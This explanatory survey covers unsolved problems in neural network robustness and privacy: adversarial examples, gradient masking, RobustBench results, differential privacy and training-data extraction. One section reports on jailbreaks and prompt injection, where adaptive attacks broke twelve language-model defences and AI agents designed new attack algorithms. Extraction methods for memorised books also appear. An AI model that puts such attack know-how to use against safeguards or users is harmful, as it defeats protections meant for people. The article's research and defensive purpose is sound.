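# Unsolved problems in neural network robustness and privacy after adversarial examples and memorisation

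## What adversarial examples and memorisation are, and how each is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring its errors with a loss function, and moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If training goes well, the network also works well on inputs that were not among the examples. For instance, an image classifier puts a new photograph in the right class, and a language model gives sensible probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) in a new text.

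A neural network that performs well on new inputs can still have two weaknesses. One is adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network answer wrongly. The other is memorisation, in which the network's weights retain pieces of the training data, sometimes well enough for a stranger to recover them. This matters when the data include private letters or copyrighted books. Both weaknesses remain after more than ten years of attempts to fix them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even the simplest version of the adversarial example problem, with tiny changes to the pixels of an image, is still largely unsolved.

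### Adversarial examples

The usual formal definition, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, starts from a natural input x, say a photograph, and a measure D of the distance between two inputs. A second input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Researchers often require as well that the model got x right, so that the small change is what flips the predicted class. The number ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change the attacker may make. (Privacy research uses the same letter for something unrelated.)

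Distance usually means one of two norms. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, often scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit in image experiments is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 3% of the brightness range. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who changes each by 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74.

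A linear classifier with four inputs is enough to show how an attacker finds the right change. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | | |
| Original x | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.3 | A |
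| Altered x′ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.1 | B |

The gradient of the score, the rate at which it changes as each input changes, is the list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker therefore lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, each by ε = 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 times the size of the weight, so together they lower it by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, which is enough to flip the answer.

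To attack a deep network, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss J, which training software already computes, to change the input in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. The step is the most damaging change within the ℓ∞ radius ε for a linear classifier, but only an approximation of it for a deep network, where stronger attacks take many small steps.

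The effect grows with the number of inputs, and four is very few. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n without changing any input by more than ε. For 3,072 inputs, weights all of size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, that shift is 9.6. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.17, because most of it cancels out, so a classifier that is barely affected by noise can still be very vulnerable to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the step on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

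Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network misclassify an image, and found changes too small to see. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or different training data. Researchers first speculated that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the networks were, if anything, too linear. Attacks on simpler learned classifiers are older, and work on spam filters goes back to at least 2004. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

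### Measuring robustness

Robustness is defined against a particular attacker, whom a threat model describes: what they know, what they may change and what they want. In the most common threat model in research, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, may alter any pixel as long as the overall change stays within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radius, and wants either any wrong answer or one chosen in advance. Real attackers have no reason to stay within the radius. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a file as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend studying the small-radius problem, because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Success on the small-radius problem is much weaker evidence that a model would withstand those conditions. Rando and colleagues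 observe that the radius has no meaning for chatbots, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt, so nobody can say which prompts are "close enough" to count.

Once the threat model is fixed, the ideal measure is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point within the radius. Computing this for a large network is infeasible because there are too many points to check, and random sampling is unlikely to find the worst one. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion.

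Researchers measure robustness by attacking the model. They search around each test input for a change that causes an error, and report the share of inputs that the model still gets right as robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but even a good attack can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy can overstate true robustness and never understate it. A defence can also make the search fail by accident, for instance by making the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. A serious test therefore needs at least an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Such attacks broke most published defences soon after they appeared.

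The other approach is to prove that no change within the radius alters the answer. The simplest proofs use a Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit change of its input. In the four-input example, the constant for the ℓ∞ norm is 8, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The score starts at 0.3, so no change smaller than 0.3/8 = 0.0375 can bring it to zero. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds at the chosen radius, and it is a lower bound on true robustness.

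For the linear classifier, the proof covers every radius below 0.0375, and the gradient step finds an adversarial example at every radius above it. For deep networks, the two methods no longer meet at a single radius. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues bounded a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers. The bound is valid, but each factor assumes the worst case for its own layer, and these worst cases rarely occur together. Eight layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 6,561. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

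### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

All training leaves traces of the data in the weights, so a definition of memorisation has to separate one example's trace from what the network learned in general. The cleanest way is to train the model many times with the example and many times without it, then compare how well the two groups of models do on it. The difference is near zero for a clear photograph of a cat, because models can learn to recognise it from the other cat pictures. It is large for a cat mislabelled "truck", because only a model trained on that picture would give that answer. The theorist Vitaly Feldman proposed this leave-one-out definition. Retraining a large language model many times takes too much compute, which is why, according to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), researchers have proposed so many substitutes.

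Most of the substitutes rely on extraction, which means recovering a training example, exactly or nearly, from the model's outputs. The standard test gives the model the opening of a training text and checks whether it continues word for word. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) distinguishes this "discoverable" memorisation from the "extractable" kind, where any prompt counts, including one from an attacker who has never seen the text. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay for lawyers, uses two pictures to show how memorisation differs from ordinary learning. The image generator Stable Diffusion had memorised a photograph in its training data, and produced a slightly grainy copy of it when given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz". Another generator, asked for Darth Vader in a bike accident in Telford, drew a recognisable Vader in a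 scene that no training image contained. The second picture may raise copyright questions, but the model made it by combining things it had learned separately.

With text, memorisation is harder to distinguish from guessing, because a capable model can guess a predictable sentence it never trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that the open language model OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended, and gave the model 50 tokens of each. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore good guesses. With 50-token completions the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so long matches are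 rare but much better evidence of memorisation. Earlier studies had mostly relied on judgement to separate memorisation from guessing. This comparison estimates the rate of guessing, but it depends on how similar the two sets of passages are, and newer text can quote older text.

Extraction can also miss text that is stored in a model's weights. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was realistically recoverable word for word within 100,000 attempts. The model gave the rest of the memorised text a far higher probability than comparable unseen prose, but one still too low for the text to be recovered by sampling in practice.

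How much a memorised string matters depends partly on how common it was in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a measure called k-eidetic memorisation, which counts a string as memorised if an attacker can extract it and it appears in at most k training examples. Memorising a name and phone number that appear together in two documents is a greater privacy risk than memorising an everyday word that appears in millions.

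Membership inference is a less ambitious attack than extraction. The attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning*, present it as a game. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw a record from the training set or a new one from the same population. The attacker examines the record and the model and guesses where the record came from. The attacker's advantage is twice the success rate minus one, so blind guessing gives zero and being right 60% of the time gives 0.2. If membership is itself sensitive, as with patients of an HIV clinic, a successful attack does harm even if the model reveals none of the record's contents.

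The game depends on "in the training set" having a clear meaning. For language models the meaning is often unclear, because their training data contain many slightly different versions of the same passages. Cooper and colleagues set a tolerance in advance and count near-duplicates within it as members.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, and the procedure has to be random to have it. Let M be the procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

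Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one unit can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. This ε is unrelated to the perturbation radius.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, illustrates differential privacy with a poll about illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads, but if it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. A drug user answers "yes" with probability 75%, and anyone else does so with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" proves little, but the pollster can still estimate the overall share of users because the coins' probabilities are known. Private training of neural networks similarly adds random noise to each update of the weights.

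The guarantee limits what anyone can conclude from the trained model. Suppose ε = 2 and δ = 0, and an observer initially thinks it 50% likely that a certain record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 1. Training is at most e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely to produce any given model with the record as without it, so seeing the model can raise the odds to at most 7.39 to 1, a probability of about 88%. Bernau and colleagues prove that the general bound for a 50% start is 1/(1 + e^−ε), even for an observer who knows every other record and watches every step of training. With a nonzero δ, the bound holds except with probability δ. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be far smaller than one over the number of records.

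The limit on membership inference depends heavily on how confident the observer already is that a record was in the training data. An observer who starts at 10% confidence can reach at most 45% at ε = 2, but 94% at ε = 5, as Ted points out. At ε = 8, an observer who starts at 50% can reach 99.97%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection against membership inference. The same ε = 8 can still give strong protection against extraction. If a random nine-digit number appears in one record, a blind guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and access to the trained model can multiply that chance by at most 2,981, to about three in a million (plus δ).

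An observer whose belief rises from 87% to 88% has learned almost nothing from the model, even though the final belief is high. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore treats the change in belief as the better guide for deciding whether to release data. Privacy guarantees also should not block general knowledge. If a model learns from thousands of patients that smoking harms the lungs, an observer learns something about every smoker, including those who never gave their data. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) reviews ways of separating this knowledge from what leaked about one person, such as comparing the observer's conclusions with those they would have drawn had that person's data been missing.

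A differential privacy guarantee holds per privacy unit. If the unit is a document and one person wrote twenty of them, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each document weakens to ε = 20 for the person.

### What lies between attacks and proofs

Attacks and formal guarantees provide opposite bounds on both robustness and privacy leakage. An adversarial attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound. A successful extraction or membership inference attack gives a lower bound on how much the model leaks, and differential privacy guarantees an upper bound.

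Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The best known attack breaks 300 of those, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 60%. A proof succeeds for 400 images, so its certified accuracy is 40%. The attack fails on another 200 images that have no proof, and a better attack might break them or a sharper proof might cover them. For privacy, suppose a proof shows that a training procedure's ε is at most 8, and an auditor's membership attack flags 30% of true members and 5% of non-members. If δ is negligible, the ratio between those two rates can be at most e^ε. The ratio is 6, so the true ε is between ln 6, or about 1.8, and 8. A real auditor must also allow for sampling error, and according to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, older methods needed an impractical number of trained models to get a useful answer.

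The width of such a gap does not show whether the attack is too weak or the proven bound is too loose. In privacy, some gap can be expected to remain because the guarantee covers an observer who knows far more than most real attackers. The attack and the guarantee must also bound the same quantity. An attack within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a proof for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 do not, and neither do an audit that plants single sentences in the training data and a guarantee that covers all of a person's data.

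Most of the open questions about robustness and memorisation lie in these two gaps. Better attacks and proofs narrow them one model or training procedure at a time, whereas general theorems cover every model of a certain size, or every learning algorithm with a certain amount of data or computing time. If a theorem shows that small networks cannot be robust on some kind of data, no future certificate for a small network will reach the top of its gap on that data. If accurate learning on some kind of data requires memorisation, no training procedure can eliminate leakage without losing accuracy. These theorems rest on assumptions about the data, and it is often unknown whether photographs or ordinary text satisfy them.

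## Attacks on defended models

### Adversarial training

Of the defences that researchers have tried against adversarial examples, adversarial training has the best record. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training picks the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way:

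min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image with correct label y, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and L is the loss of the network f_θ. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the attacked images.

For the four-input classifier described earlier, the exact solution to the inner maximisation is the change that lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.1. Training uses this lower score and adjusts the weights until the score stays positive after the attack. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats a small version of the fast gradient sign step and, after each step, pulls any pixel that has moved further than ε back to that limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on single-step attacks in 2014, and Aleksander Madry and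 colleagues established the many-step version in 2018. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Using less computation for the attack that generates training examples can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the attack it trains on but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compared four fast training methods at a radius of 16/255. Two of them produced networks that classified about 70–75% of unaltered images correctly but none under a strong attack.

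### Gradient masking

Many other defences looked strong because they interfered with the attacker's search for adversarial examples. In gradient masking, a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial examples still exist.

Suppose a defender rounds each of the four inputs to the nearest 0.1 before classifying them. A tiny change to an input then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker which way to change the inputs. But the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. With ε = 0.06, this attack changes the inputs to 0.44, 0.46, 0.24 and 0.66, which round to 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. The score falls from 0.3 to −0.5 and the answer flips. Without rounding, the same changes would have lowered the score only to −0.18.

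Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this trick for real networks, along with remedies for other kinds of masking. If a defence changes its input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it passes the input through so many steps of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker can often restate the search in different variables. They then tested every defence at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, leaving out those with formal proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and the seventh partially, leaving 55%. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Madry's version still classified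 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. (CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, such as horses, ships and trucks.)

Masking leaves signs that an evaluator can check for. Attacks should work better with many steps than with one, and better with access to the weights than without it. With no limit on the size of the change, any attack should succeed every time. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described a defence from a leading security conference that failed such a check. The network was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and its accuracy rose under its developers' own attack. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

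Developers responded to these failures by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share who did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. The tests did not help much. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Many developers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools.

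Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so the result does not give the failure rate of defences in general. But it is strong evidence that neither peer review nor a developer's own adaptive test can be relied on to catch a broken defence. They were careful not to dismiss the underlying ideas, some of which might work in another form.

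### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein offered a partial remedy in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer cannot weaken it by tuning it badly. Two are improved versions of PGD, the third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients, which helps against gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Using all four matters because some classifiers defeat one or two of the attacks entirely, and attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

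The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack. The best robust accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is 73.71%, for an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues. The table includes this network and five others from the leaderboard. MeanSparse is the same network with an added component that damps small internal variations. The k-winners-take-all network is designed to break up its gradients, and the neural ODE network computes part of its output by solving a differential equation.

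| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Madry's adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

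MeanSparse seems to improve on the network it modifies, but it does slightly worse than that network when an attack takes the added component into account. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives MeanSparse's uncorrected 75.28% as the robust accuracy of the best model.

Progress has slowed. The leading entry from October 2020 scores 65.87%, about 22 points above Madry's network, and the next four years added about 8 more. Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at this radius and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

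The newer *DIGN* (2026) combines a robust network with random noise and a smoothing filter. It reports 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would top the list if the result survives outside testing. Many broken defences have also used noise and filtering, which is a reason to wait for those tests before accepting the result. A larger version scored 82.09% on unaltered images and 82.07% under one ℓ2 attack. The drop of only 0.02 percentage points may mean that the defence is very good, but the attack's radius may also have been too small or its search may have failed.

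### Defences of language models

Developers of language models defend against two main threats. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of these kinds. Reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, usually on a fixed list of known attacks. On one standard benchmark's fixed attacks, for instance, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and, in a few cases, gradients.

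| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
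| A hidden test the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

Attackers who knew nothing about the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing its design raised their success rate to 95%.

The rates are not comparable across rows because each defence was tested on its own benchmark. The attackers also had generous resources, including access to the confidence score that a filter gave each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be beaten and did not measure how much effort it takes. A filter that failed these tests can still stop a casual attacker, and the researchers recommend filters for that limited purpose.

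People were better attackers than programs in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. On a selected set of scenarios, the more than 500 participants collectively beat the defences every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This fits a 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own. That claim now looks weaker. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break image defences on their own, with uneven results. In its practice exercises, agents cut one network's accuracy from 93% to zero but left another's at 80%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents built on commercial coding models designed new algorithms for attacking language models, which beat more than 30 existing ones. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks, so they were mostly improving on human ideas. Even so, if agents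 can do the tedious part of adapting an attack, developers have less reason to test only against a fixed list of attacks.

### Defences that have held

Adversarial training has held up for years. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for Madry's network in 2018, and the best attack on RobustBench now reduces it to 44.04% at almost the same radius. Most of the defences published alongside it fell to nearly zero. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists its main weaknesses as poor scaling to large models and little protection against kinds of change not seen in training. Adversarial training also requires running the attack inside the training loop. Nasr and colleagues think the language model defences that trained on ready-made attacks failed because they did not do this.

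The most promising candidate defences for language models leave the model unchanged and restrict the actions it can take. An ordinary program checks each action the model attempts against a policy. The program does not interpret language, so it cannot follow injected instructions. The model may still follow them, but the program blocks any resulting action that violates the policy, such as a payment or a deletion. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Progent, on a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of the benchmark's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

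This evidence is encouraging but thin. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written attack template and did not try an optimised attack. A properly adapted attack should do at least as well as a generic one, so the adapted attack's 2.6% success rate, against 4.2% for the generic attack, may reflect the template more than Progent. They also warn that developers of similar systems have tested them mostly on fixed lists of attacks, as developers of the twelve broken defences did. Even a perfect checker would cover only actions. It would not stop a chatbot from producing harmful text, and it would fail if a user pasted in hostile text that the system then treated as the user's own words.

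### Whether scale will solve the problem

Larger models and more data have improved so many abilities that it is natural to expect the same for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this for adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

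L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E does not, although better synthetic images lower both E and B. The fit helped in choosing an efficient balance between network size and amount of data for the record network, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A horse, for example,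 no longer looked like a horse. Part of the apparent ceiling therefore comes from the threat model, under which any change within the radius counts as harmless.

The 10³⁰ figure is less reliable than the general shape of the curve. It comes from extrapolating the trend a billionfold beyond the largest training run, the human study was small, and a better training method would change the constants. The finding that today's methods gain very little from extra compute is better supported, since it describes networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained.

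Scale seems to help with a different problem outside adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. Based on the data trend alone, a model trained on 22 billion images would still fail about 23% of the time. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so each figure probably includes some of the other factor's effect.

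Most of these attacks were standard distortions such as blur, coloured masks, pasted objects and changes of artistic style. They did not use the model's gradients or adapt to the model. The study therefore shows that bigger models handle such distortions better, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who searches for the most damaging image. A network with ordinary training, for example, handles random noise well but scores zero on RobustBench.

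Another option is to spend more compute when the model answers. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that letting OpenAI's reasoning models think for longer pushed the success rate of many text attacks towards zero. The gain was small for attacks that used altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025) that the success rate of these attacks on one OpenAI model fell only from 46% to 39%, even with the most thinking time that Zaremba and colleagues allowed.

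McDonald and colleagues suspected that thinking helps only if the model can make sense of the altered image. They took three related image-and-text models with no, some and a lot of adversarial training, and told each to ignore any text in a picture. An attacker then altered the picture to make the model obey that text. The instruction made the most robust model considerably harder to attack, made almost no difference to the middle one, and left the undefended one slightly easier to attack. In a separate test, a reasoning model gained little from longer thinking until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. Inference compute seems to multiply the robustness that training has provided, so relying on it does not avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training.

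### Whether language models make the problem harder

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models no longer has the conditions that made progress measurable in research on images. An attack on an image classifier aims for a wrong label, which a program can check. With a chatbot, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave that to another language model, which can itself be fooled. A developer could even guarantee a perfect score by building the same judge into the defence and blocking everything it flags.

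Attacks on language models are also harder to find. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but text changes a whole token at a time, and gradients are a poor guide to which token to choose. Image researchers could rely on an automated search to find nearly the worst case, whereas the best attacks on chatbots often come from people. Companies also change their models without notice, so another researcher may be unable to repeat a test. Carlini said in his talk that he could judge a new image defence in two days, but he doubted that anyone in the world could do so for a language model.

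One of several replies that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the newer task may be simpler in one respect. In every context, an image classifier has to give the right answer, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as bomb-making instructions. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, and that forbidden outputs are hard to define because the same content can be worded in so many ways.

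That answer works for harmful text but is less convincing for harmful actions. Payment records show whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, and Rando and colleagues accept that the success of a prompt injection is often easy to measure. A defence like Progent turns the problem into one of permissions, which security engineers have studied for decades. The best reply is therefore that some of the new problems, unlike the image problem, let the defender avoid relying on the model's robustness.

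Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true of typical attacks but much less true of the worst ones. For example, a low success rate on a single attempt is little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues report Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced. Prompt injections against it in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

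Eight months after Rando's paper, Nasr and colleagues published work that partly answers it. Researchers can still show that a language model defence is broken, though it remains much harder to show that one works. Nasr and colleagues needed several kinds of automated attack and hundreds of people to show that defences were broken.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Testing cannot show this, because the next attack may use an idea nobody has tried. A long record of failed attacks is still evidence, which is why researchers trust Madry's 44% more than a new defence's 76%. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people have tried to break the defence, and they try much harder with famous defences than with obscure ones.

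A network's robust accuracy, as measured by attacks, is an upper bound on its true robustness, and only a proof can limit how much lower the true value is. RobustBench lists one small network that was designed to be easy to verify. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, but it scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so no future attack can lower its score by more than 0.4 points. For the leading network, the attack results show only that true robustness is at most 73.71%.

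## Extraction of training data from released models

A successful extraction is stronger evidence that a model memorised its training data than a failed attack is that it didn't. If a model produces a long passage of its training data that nobody put in the prompt, its weights must hold that passage in some form. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, including rare and sensitive ones. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to answer as an assistant rather than continue a text, but in 2023 Milad Nasr and others got version 3.5 to output training data. They could not see OpenAI's training set, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text that the company had probably used. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest of these matches at just over 4,000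 characters.

### The usual test and its probabilistic version

Most studies since then have used the same test. The researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words). The model picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so a prompt always gets the same continuation and the result is either yes or no.

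In ordinary use, models choose their tokens partly at random, and then it matters how often a passage comes out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore use a probabilistic version of the test that Jamie Hayes and others had proposed. The chance of getting the exact continuation is the product of the chances of its tokens:

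p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

One pass of the text through the model gives the probability of each of the 50 tokens, and multiplying these gives p, the probability of the whole continuation, without any sampling. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance produces the whole continuation only 0.5% of the time, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

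The 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model has a probability p = 35.2% of producing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* on each attempt. The expected number of attempts until the quotation appears is 1/p, or about 2.84. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs 7 attempts, the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95. For a passage at the 0.1% threshold, the expected number is 1,000, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 attempts.

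### Copies that are not quite exact

Both tests miss a copy that differs from the original by a comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give another example from *The Great Gatsby*, this time with a 13-billion-weight Llama. The model produces the exact passage 14.3% of the time, but the usual test records a failure because the greedy continuation is a slightly different version with a probability of 14.8%. A third close version has a probability of 6.7%. The three versions have a combined probability of 35.8%, so an attacker who would accept any of them needs about three attempts on average.

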